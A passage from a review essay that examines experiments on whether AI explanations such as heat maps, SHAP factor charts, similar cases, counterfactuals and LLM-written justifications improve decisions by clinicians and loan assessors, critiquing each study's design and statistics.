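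Neither experiment provides much evidence about how people respond to the AI's errors. According to the supplement to Senoner and colleagues' paper, the AI was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. The differences in how many errors people overruled are therefore only about half a board per worker and a third of an X-ray per radiologist, always on the same few images.

The factory heat maps may have worked better because they were easier to check. The factory's AI scored each photograph by its similarity to pictures of faultless boards, and the heat map coloured the places that differed most. Workers also had a picture of a faultless board on the screen, so they could compare the bright spot with the same place in that picture and see whether a component was missing. The radiologists had Grad-CAM maps instead, and no picture of the same patient's lungs when healthy.

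Senoner and colleagues argue that heat maps let experts check the AI against their own knowledge. But when they repeated the factory task with untrained online workers, the gain was 6.3 points, nearly as large as for the experts. If expert knowledge were essential, the untrained workers should have gained much less. A simpler explanation is that the heat maps mostly showed people where to look on a crowded board.

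### Naming what is in the region

When a heat map highlights part of a mole, a dermatologist still has to work out what is suspicious about it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that marks regions and describes them in dermatologists' terms. For example, it might outline the edge of a mole and add that the pigment there forms an irregular network. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, than when they used an AI that gave only a diagnosis.

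The follow-up found that the diagnoses themselves improved. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone, or about half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist across the 16 images. That gain would matter across thousands of patients, although 16 images are a small basis for estimating it. Because the explanations combined marked regions with words, the experiment can't show how much the regions contributed.

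The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system and when a lesion was complex. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as higher cognitive load. The extra stops could also be a good sign, since someone who doubts a diagnosis should look at the image more closely.

Research on prostate MRI also suggests that naming what is in a region helps. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten radiologists rated heat maps and related explanations poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In a companion experiment, also with ten radiologists, such explanations did not help them detect lesions. In a third experiment, seven radiologists used explanations based on clinical concepts, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scores. The groups were small and the designs differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

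### When the model has learned the wrong thing

A faithful heat map should help users notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw a standard model's predictions for three patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for three others. About half also saw heat maps.

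*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common at that age but is not a sign of pneumonia.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. Heat maps therefore reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a little or not at all. Even a reduction of 7.2 points would have undone less than two-thirds of the 11.3-point drop.

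The heat maps in this experiment seem to have pointed to the model's real fault. To identify it, though, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density is related to age, and conclude that the model was predicting pneumonia from age. A plain warning that the model rates everyone over 80 as likely to have pneumonia would have made these steps unnecessary, but developers can only write that warning if they already know about the bias.

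Heat maps, alone or with numerical descriptions, also didn't reduce overreliance on wrong AI suggestions among radiologists reading mammograms. Ud Din and colleagues cite this finding from an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so a fault in a heat map method can't explain the result.

### Marked regions or a typical example

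In one experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice said to come from an AI tool. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the regions behind the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own. Radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the boxes were tidier than most real heat maps.

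When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, with no detectable difference between the two. Physicians with boxes also spent less time considering the advice and followed it more readily, whether or not it was correct. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification.

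This makes sense because a box takes only a moment to look at, while a second X-ray has to be compared with the first. In comparing them, the physician may find differences that weaken the case for good advice as well as bad. The physicians did not rate either display as detectably more useful.

The benefit of boxes over examples also depended on expertise and on the confidence figure next to the advice. When the advice was correct, radiologists benefited from boxes only if the tool reported low confidence, and other physicians only if it reported high confidence. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether boxes were better than no explanation.

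### Reading the same scans twice

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) tested heat maps with three radiologists in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. The radiologists judged 912 lung CT images without heat maps and then judged the same images again with Grad-CAM heat maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

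The order of the readings could have produced much of this gain. All three radiologists used the heat maps in their second reading, and Nady and colleagues describe no break between the two. People who look at a scan again may catch a mistake without help, and they are usually faster with an image they have already seen. An accuracy of 96.7% means about 30 errors in 912 images. If a second look alone had corrected half of them, accuracy would have reached 98.4%.

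The heat maps may also have revealed the model's answer. The model was 99.5% accurate on its own test set, so a radiologist who saw a bright patch over a nodule could do very well by agreeing with the model. The test set also had 912 images, which came from 24 patients, with about 38 images each. Neighbouring slices of the same lung look much alike, so the images are less varied than they would be if each came from a different patient.

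A better design would have half the radiologists start with heat maps and the other half without, leave several weeks between readings, and show the model's verdict both times. Ud Din and colleagues describe several experiments that come closer to isolating the heat map's effect. In one, Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans, first unaided, then with the AI's verdict, and finally with a heat map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the verdict and to 88.5% with the heat map added, but the second gain was not statistically significant, even though coming last should have favoured the heat map here too. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the heat map, 31% were changed for the worse.

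An experiment with 16 orthopaedists also found that they were no more accurate when they saw heat maps with the AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. In a 2025 experiment on breast cancer, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the researchers added confidence scores and maps of the tumour's location to the AI's output. Yet clinicians tend to like heat maps. In a survey that Ud Din and colleagues also cover, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM heat maps of chest X-rays high ratings for understandability and trust.

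These results are compatible with the gains that Senoner and colleagues found. Their radiologists rejected 28% of the AI's correct verdicts when they saw only a score, so heat maps had many mistaken rejections to reduce. If people already accept most good advice, a display that makes them more willing to agree can't help much, and it may make bad advice more persuasive. The quality of the map could matter too. In another experiment with 16 clinicians, heat maps made from a network's earlier layers led to higher accuracy than maps made from the later layers, which Grad-CAM normally uses.

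### Does the heat map mark what the model used?

All of these experiments depend on heat maps of uncertain quality. A heat map may not accurately show which parts of the image the model relied on, and it may mark an area that does not contain the disease.

In the best-known check of faithfulness, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones, layer by layer, and made the heat maps again. A scrambled network can no longer recognise anything, so its heat maps should look very different. Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from some other methods, including Guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same, apparently because these methods largely trace the edges of objects in the image.

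*Grad-CAM* also proposed a sharper version of its method, called Guided Grad-CAM. In the original experiments, this version helped untrained people pick the stronger of two networks that made identical predictions. Much of its convincing-looking fine detail comes from the photograph and would be there whatever the network had learned.

Passing this check only rules out a gross failure. A more demanding test is to change the top-ranked input, which for an image means covering the hottest area. This should lower the score more than covering a random patch of the same size. But a grey square on an X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, and it may lower the score for that reason alone.

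In a later study with stricter tests, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Nishanth Arun and colleagues examined eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps changed when the networks were scrambled, whether separately trained models produced similar maps, and whether the maps marked the right area. Every method failed at least one test.

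Senoner and colleagues made heat maps with two other methods for the eight X-rays in which their AI had detected a lesion. The average correlation with the Grad-CAM maps was 0.92 for one method and 0.63 for the other, so the choice of method made only a moderate difference to what radiologists saw. This agreement isn't good evidence that the maps were faithful to the model, because methods that share a weakness can produce similar maps that all misrepresent it.

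Researchers test whether a heat map marks the disease by comparing it with a radiologist's outline. One measure is intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Another is the pointing game, which counts how often the hottest point falls inside the outline. Nady and colleagues report an average intersection over union of 0.72 and a pointing game score of 0.91. If the two regions were equal in size, 0.72 would mean that each shared about 84% of its area with the other. The few lesions that the maps missed or marked too faintly were typically under 3 millimetres or low in contrast. Nady and colleagues say the scores cover all 912 images, but it is unclear how they could, because about half of the images showed no cancer and presumably had no lesion to outline.

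Results for chest X-rays are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Adriel Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM generally located disease better than six other methods but clearly worse than a radiologist. The gap was widest for small or irregularly shaped findings, where a radiologist would most want help.

A well-placed heat map also isn't necessarily faithful to the model. A faithful heat map for the biased pneumonia model would highlight the patient's bones and score badly against a radiologist's outline of the infected lung. A developer who chose heat map methods only by their match to such outlines would reject that map, and might prefer one that marked the infection and hid the bias.

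## Do factor charts, similar cases and counterfactuals help with records and numbers?

Patient records and loan files have an advantage over images because every input already has a name. A heat map can mark a patch of lung without showing what the network detected there, but a factor chart can show that a high lactate level raised a sepsis score. Many of these charts are made with SHAP, whose output hospital staff in Van Dort and colleagues' review often had trouble reading.

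### How SHAP divides a prediction

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the inputs are the team members, and the earnings are the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction.

Take an invented sepsis model with three inputs: age, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The average predicted risk is 20%, and the prediction for one patient is 35%. SHAP accounts for the difference as follows:

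20% + 12 (lactate) + 6 (age) − 3 (blood pressure) = 35%

To calculate these contributions, the software enters the patient's values into the model one at a time and records how the prediction changes. For inputs it has not yet entered, it fills in values from other patients and averages the predictions. An input's effect depends on which values have already been entered. Here, entering lactate first raises the prediction from 20% to 30%, but entering it after age raises it from 24% to 39%, because high lactate adds more to the predicted risk for older people in this model. SHAP therefore averages each input's effect over every possible order.

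| Order of revealing | Lactate | Age | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, age, blood pressure | +10 | +9 | −4 |
| Lactate, blood pressure, age | +10 | +8 | −3 |
| Age, lactate, blood pressure | +15 | +4 | −4 |
| Age, blood pressure, lactate | +14 | +4 | −3 |
| Blood pressure, lactate, age | +9 | +8 | −2 |
| Blood pressure, age, lactate | +14 | +3 | −2 |
| Average | +12 | +6 | −3 |

As a formula, this is

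$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i, \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction, $\phi_0$ the baseline and $\phi_i$ the contribution of input $i$. $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that the software has already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the model knows only those. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. Lactate comes first in two of the six orders, for example, so its effect on its own has a weight of one third.

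Three inputs have 6 possible orders, but 20 inputs have more than two quintillion, so software uses shortcuts or samples for many models. Filling in values from other patients can also create combinations that no real patient would have. A SHAP chart can therefore somewhat misrepresent the model even though its bars add up exactly.

### The same patient in two other formats

A display of similar cases might show a nurse two earlier patients whose lactate, age and blood pressure were close to the current patient's, with the model's prediction and the outcome for each. If the model predicted sepsis for both and neither developed it, the nurse has reason to doubt the new alert.

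Suppose the alert goes off when the predicted risk reaches 30%. The screen might show a counterfactual: with a lactate of 2.5 instead of 4, the predicted risk would have been 29% and the alert would not have gone off. This helps the nurse judge how close the decision was, which the factor chart does not show directly.

### Mistaking a contribution for a cause

Lowering lactate, like lowering a fever, would leave the infection in place, but a doctor who sees "lactate +12" may conclude that it would reduce the patient's risk to 23%. If the lactate level is left out, this model predicts 21% from age and blood pressure alone, a drop of 14 points rather than 12.

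Negative contributions can also mislead. If the patient's blood pressure is normal only because a drug is raising it, the −3 is falsely reassuring.

*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* used SHAP to rank the inputs to a model of which patients recover from diabetes after weight-loss surgery. The inputs included eating frequency and snacking. Five clinicians rated the charts as understandable and potentially helpful for planning care after surgery. The paper warns that the rankings are specific to the model, may change with the sample and should be used only to suggest hypotheses. The charts therefore aren't evidence that patients should snack less, though that advice may be sound.

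Counterfactuals carry the same risk, perhaps to a greater degree, because they are worded as changes. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of cardiovascular staff, cautions that counterfactuals need clinically meaningful constraints and careful interpretation when used to choose treatment.

Technical training doesn't prevent people from misreading factor charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another charting tool, and surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted them too readily. Some rationalized suspicious patterns in the charts when they should have questioned the data. More encouragingly, *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) had 15 nurses and 15 other providers complete eight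 assessments each and, as its title states, found that the charts made the tool easier to interpret.

### Blood orders and sore throats

SHAP charts can change what doctors do. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025), Sujeong Hur and colleagues gave 63 surgeons and physicians six written cases of patients about to have surgery. The doctors decided on blood products for each patient before and after seeing the AI's advice. They saw either the AI's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation in words.

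Hur and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. This share, called the weight of advice, averaged 0.50 when people saw the result alone, 0.61 when they also saw the chart, and 0.73 when they saw the chart and the clinical explanation. At these averages, a doctor who first ordered 2 units of blood and was advised to order 6 would end up ordering about 4.0, 4.4 and 4.9 units, respectively.

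The chart made the advice more persuasive, and adding a few sentences of clinical reasoning increased its persuasiveness further by about the same amount. But giving the advice more weight helps only if the advice is better than what the doctor would have ordered without it.

Other studies have found less effect on clinicians' attitudes. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a tool's output did not significantly change satisfaction, trust or understanding. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors prescribing for sepsis rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI's suggestions.

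*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared how three displays affected diagnosis. Each of the 121 US telehealth providers saw four patients with only the Centor score, then four other patients' throat photographs and symptoms with the AI's prediction. One group also saw figures on the AI's past performance. Another saw a factor chart for four visible signs, such as redness and pus. The third saw four example photographs, two from patients with the predicted diagnosis and two from patients with the opposite one.

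| | Performance figures | Factor chart | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strep patients identified | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Patients without strep identified | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement with the AI | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Similar cases did better than the factor chart for patients without strep (p = 0.001), but each provider saw only two such patients, so the difference was half a patient per provider. The differences in testing were not significant.

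The more serious limitation is that the AI was a mock-up whose predictions were always right, so agreeing with it more often necessarily made providers more accurate. The researchers also picked the similar cases by hand, and a real system's automatic choices might be less convincing. All three groups identified far more strep patients than the 10% they had identified with the Centor score, but this is weak evidence about explanations because no group saw the AI's prediction on its own. The Centor score also put the risk for strep patients at only 11–17%, so a provider who followed it would reasonably have answered "negative".

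### Loan decisions with an AI that is often wrong

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a study of 288 people, mostly with little experience of lending. After a practice round with feedback, they accepted or rejected eight loan applications with help from an AI that was right about five of them.

One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy in earlier testing, which was 83%. The other four groups each saw all of this plus a different type of explanation: a SHAP chart, three similar applications, three counterfactuals, or a rule stating conditions under which the AI nearly always makes the same prediction.

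Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP chart, but the two formats had similar estimated effects on accuracy. Counterfactuals raised the odds of a correct decision (correct decisions divided by wrong ones) by an estimated 48%, and factor charts raised them by 40%. Neither result met the threshold of p < 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set to allow for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.015 for counterfactuals and 0.035 for factor charts). The paper's abstract says that counterfactuals improved accuracy and factor charts did not, which is a stronger claim than these results support. With estimates this close, the experiment gives little reason to prefer one format over the other.

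A follow-up analysis is more favourable to counterfactuals. They widened the gap between how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice, as a good explanation should. Judging by the published coefficients, this happened mainly because people rejected more of the wrong advice. With counterfactuals, the odds of a correct decision were about 2.4 times as high when the AI was wrong and nearly unchanged when it was right. People also found the decisions easier with counterfactuals when the AI was right. But Cau and Spano ran this analysis after their main tests, and it included only three loans that the AI got wrong, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

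Similar cases had no measurable effect, even though they looked almost identical to the counterfactuals on the screen. Participants who saw the AI's predictions averaged about 52% accuracy, but would have reached 62.5% by accepting every prediction.

Cau and Spano also expected explanations to work better for people who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those who saw explanations, people who scored above and below the median did not differ detectably in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = 0.47). Both groups said that the applicant's details mattered most, followed by the explanation and then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

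### Is a confidence figure enough?

A confidence figure takes less space and less time to read than a chart. If it helped people just as much, there would be little reason to add the chart. In the loan experiment, people followed the AI much more often when its confidence was high.

| AI's prediction | Loans | How often people followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% |
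| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% |

Some of this difference may come from the loans themselves rather than the confidence figures shown. Cau and Spano used the model's own confidence instead of assigning figures at random, and that confidence may have been high for applications that people would also have found straightforward. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the same loan with different confidence figures, or with none.

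The selection of loans also made the confidence figure a bad guide. Only two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. Someone who accepted the high-confidence predictions and rejected the low-confidence ones would have got three of the eight loans right. The low figures ranged from 9% to 43%, which many people would take to mean that the AI was probably wrong. Cau and Spano had calculated confidence from the model's uncertainty, on a different scale from the probability a model gives its preferred answer, which should be at least 50% when there are only two options.

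Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, then used data from 242 people in this experiment and another about screening job candidates to compare factor charts with more general descriptions of how the AI works, such as rules. When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, and a factor chart multiplied them by 1.46. According to the fitted model, people were right in about 49% of low-confidence cases with a general description and 59% with a factor chart. In high-confidence cases, the figures were 73% and 81%.

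Confidence was therefore the stronger predictor, but the factor chart was associated with a further gain at both levels. Since the AI was right in all of these cases, the chart may simply have made people more willing to agree with it.

When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of factor charts seemed to depend on people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. People with a lower need for cognition were less likely to copy the wrong answer when they saw a factor chart than when they saw a general description, while people with a higher need were more likely to copy it. Perhaps people with a higher need studied the chart and convinced themselves that the AI was right. But this result comes from 133 decisions and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), so it is too weak to justify giving different people different displays.

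This second analysis can't show whether confidence alone would have been enough, because everyone in it saw an explanation. The loan experiment tests this more directly, because one group saw the confidence figure without an explanation. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between that group and the groups with explanations. However, each group had only about 48 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

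An older experiment did vary whether people saw the confidence figure. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues had participants predict people's incomes with an AI's help. Participants who saw the AI's confidence were better at adjusting their trust to how reliable each prediction was, while a factor chart had no such effect. But the confidence figure did not make their final decisions more accurate. A low figure gives people a reason to doubt the AI but not a better answer, and if they struggle with the same cases as the AI, their own guess may be no more accurate.

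Confidence figures also need to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Otherwise, the figures will mislead the people who pay most attention to them.

### Why similar cases may expose mistakes

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) studied how people decide to overrule an AI. The 26 participants judged either whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions an online biography described. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction while thinking aloud. In this second round, eight cases came with factor scores, and the other eight each came with two similar cases. For each similar case, the screen showed the AI's prediction and the true answer.

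In the income task, accuracy was 61.1% without AI, 60.6% with factor scores and 71.1% with similar cases. In the biography task, it was 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2%. The AI alone was right 62.5% of the time, so people clearly outperformed both the AI and their own unaided accuracy only when they saw similar cases.

| Correct answers | With factor scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (130 decisions): alone | 95 | 88 |
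| AI right: with the AI | 114 | 114 |
| AI wrong (78 decisions): alone | 31 | 38 |
| AI wrong: with the AI | 16 | 34 |

When the AI was right, people gave the same number of correct answers whether they saw factor scores or similar cases. When it was wrong, they gave about half as many correct answers with factor scores and only slightly fewer with similar cases.

Much of this seems to come from one warning sign, that the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases. This was true in 23 of the 78 decisions where people saw wrong advice and similar cases. People gave the correct answer in 20 of those 23, but in only 14 of the other 55. The AI was never wrong about both similar cases when its current advice was right, so people who doubted the advice for this reason were not misled.

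Factor scores offer no such obvious sign. A person needs to know how much age should matter to find fault with a long bar for it, and few people have a precise view on that. Some participants couldn't judge the scores and deferred to the AI. In the biography task, coloured highlights on influential words also led people to skim. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". Several found the highlighted words meaningless but still accepted the wrong prediction.

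Participants' preferences did not match these results. Eleven preferred factor scores, ten preferred similar cases and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred factor scores had done better with similar cases.

Chen and colleagues describe their numerical results as exploratory, and there are reasons for caution. Nearly three-quarters of the participants used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Thinking aloud may have made them study the similar cases more carefully than usual. The experiment also had no condition with the AI's prediction alone, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the factor scores and how much from the wrong advice itself.

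### Do other experiments find the same?

A larger experiment did not find that examples protect people from errors. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 274 people identified birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 7 of 12 cases. When people had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 89% of the time with no explanation, 84% with highlighted image regions, 79% with two similar photographs and 73% with both. Final accuracy varied little, from a high of 66.9% without an explanation to a low of 63.4% with both kinds.

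Unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the similar photographs had no labels, because the researchers wanted to give each group roughly the same information. Participants could see that the birds looked alike, which made the AI's answer more believable, but they couldn't see whether the AI had identified the similar birds correctly, so they missed the warning sign that had helped Chen and colleagues' participants most.

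Other results fit this account. Cau and Spano showed people similar loan applications with the AI's predictions but not the true outcomes, and these examples had no measurable effect. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found no advantage for examples over factor scores, but Chen and colleagues point out that that study used only examples the AI got right. Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, showed people similar plates with their known fat content, and these examples helped people recognise the AI's errors.

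These experiments differ in many other ways, including the task, the participants and how the researchers chose the examples. A direct test would show two groups the same similar cases and reveal the true outcomes to only one group. A third group could see just one sentence, such as "the AI was wrong about the two most similar past cases". If the third group caught as many errors as the group that saw the cases and their outcomes, the benefit would come from knowing the AI's record on such cases, and designers could leave out the cases themselves.

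## When do written explanations help, and when do they make errors convincing?

A sentence such as "the AI was wrong about the two most similar past cases" is useful because it reports a fact that someone can look up. Most written explanations instead use details of the case at hand to justify the AI's output. People find these explanations easy to read, but software can write them as easily for wrong outputs as for right ones.

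### How software writes an explanation

One way to generate written explanations is to train a model on explanations that people wrote. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used this method for chest X-rays. An image network condenses the X-ray into a grid of numbers, from which it predicts a finding, such as pneumonia. A text generator then takes the grid and the predicted finding and writes a sentence or two linking the image to the finding. The generator learned from radiologists' routine reports, so it imitates how they describe the place, size and severity of a finding, and how they hedge.

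The generator writes one word at a time. The probability of a whole explanation is

$$P(\text{text} \mid x, \hat{y}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x, \hat{y})$$

where $x$ is the image, $\hat{y}$ the predicted finding and $w_t$ word number $t$. The predicted finding influences every word, but nothing in the calculation checks whether it is right. A network that narrowly prefers pneumonia to heart failure passes on the same label as one that is almost certain.

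A general language model can justify an answer it is given without special training, as ChatGPT did with the labels on genuine and fake reviews. For example, suppose an invented patient has a cough, a slight fever, swollen legs and hazy lungs. A model can cite the cough, fever and haze to justify "pneumonia", or the swollen legs and haze to justify "heart failure". Both explanations use only true details, but they select different ones.

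Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied explanations of answers to difficult exam problems. One language model solved the problems. For one group of participants, a second model wrote arguments that the answers were correct, including the wrong ones. For another group, it wrote arguments both for and against the same answers. Because such a model can argue for wrong answers as well as right ones, a fluent argument from it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

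Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is more likely to be faithful because it is part of the model's input when the model produces its answer. But the answer may still depend on something the reasoning leaves out.

### Right and wrong explanations of right and wrong advice

Kayser and colleagues tested their written explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, and the participant rated it "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The AI was right 70% of the time.

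Each participant used four displays in random order, for 20 X-rays each: the AI's advice alone, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with text, and with both. The researchers told participants that each display came from a different AI, although the same image network made all the predictions. They promised double pay to the most accurate fifth of participants.

Three experienced radiologists had judged in advance whether the advice was right and rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation can be largely correct even if the advice is wrong, for example when it accurately describes a hazy area but attributes it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the median, which gave four cases:

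| | Explanation in the lower half | Explanation in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice wrong** | Revealing: the AI wrongly suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanation helps doctors notice | Misleading: the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lung, and the good explanation draws doctors into agreeing |
| **Advice right** | Confusing: the AI correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but the poor explanation puts doctors off | Convincing: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia, and the good explanation supports it |

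These ratings measure whether an explanation is true of the patient, not whether it is faithful to the model.

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ detectably between the four displays. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues split the cases into groups. The figures below are estimates from their statistical model, all with p < 0.05 before correction for multiple testing.

| X-rays | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) |
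|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Text alone against text with heat map | −7.3 |
| Advice wrong | Text alone against heat map alone | −6.2 |
| Confusing | Text alone against text with heat map | +5.7 |
| Confusing | Text alone against heat map alone | +6.6 |
| Misleading or confusing | Heat map alone against no explanation | −4.9 |
| Revealing or convincing | Text with heat map against no explanation | +6.3 |
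| Revealing or convincing | Text with heat map against text alone | +7.1 |
| Revealing or convincing | Text with heat map against heat map alone | +4.5 |

People accepted the AI's advice 67.3% of the time when it was explained with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% with the other explanations. The extra agreement helped when the advice was right but poorly explained, but hurt when it was wrong. In misleading cases, people were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's mistake when they saw text than when they saw no explanation.

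The effects are modest for any one person. The AI was right 70% of the time, so each participant saw about six wrong suggestions per display, and a difference of 7.3 percentage points amounts to less than half an X-ray. Some of the differences lost statistical significance after correction for multiple testing, but the benefit of combining text with a heat map in revealing and convincing cases remained significant.

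Participants' preferences were a poor guide here too. On average, they ranked text first, the combination a close second, no explanation third and the heat map last. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### Why a heat map may counteract the text

Kayser and colleagues suggest that people rely too much on text because it sounds assertive and human. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why adding a heat map should help.

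Mistakes may be easier to see in a heat map than in text. A doctor can tell at a glance that a red patch lies over the shoulder, but has to search the X-ray to check a sentence about "patchy opacity at the left base". The usefulness ratings support this. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the *less* correct the maps were, but their ratings of text showed no such pattern.

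A doctor can also compare the written explanation with the heat map. If the text describes fluid on the left and the map highlights the right, at least one of them is wrong. If they match, the doctor should be only slightly reassured, because both come from the same image network and can share its mistakes.

Another possibility is that heat maps just make people more sceptical. Scepticism would explain why the combination did better than text on wrong advice and worse in confusing cases. It explains the gain in revealing and convincing cases less well, because the AI is right in convincing cases and a sceptic would do worse there.

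However, the combination is not a safe default. In misleading and confusing cases, it lowered accuracy by an estimated 3.9 points compared with no explanation (p = 0.06), and doctors usually don't know in advance which kind of case they have.

### Radiologists with step-by-step text

Text did improve diagnosis in a more recent experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. A control group received no advice, and three groups saw different kinds of advice from GPT-4, a language model that can also read images.

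| Advice | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

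Radiologists shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those shown its short output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors.

But the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or from 15 to 16 correct cases out of 20. If every radiologist had copied the extra correct diagnosis without reading the reasoning, that would have produced 5 of the 7.2 points.

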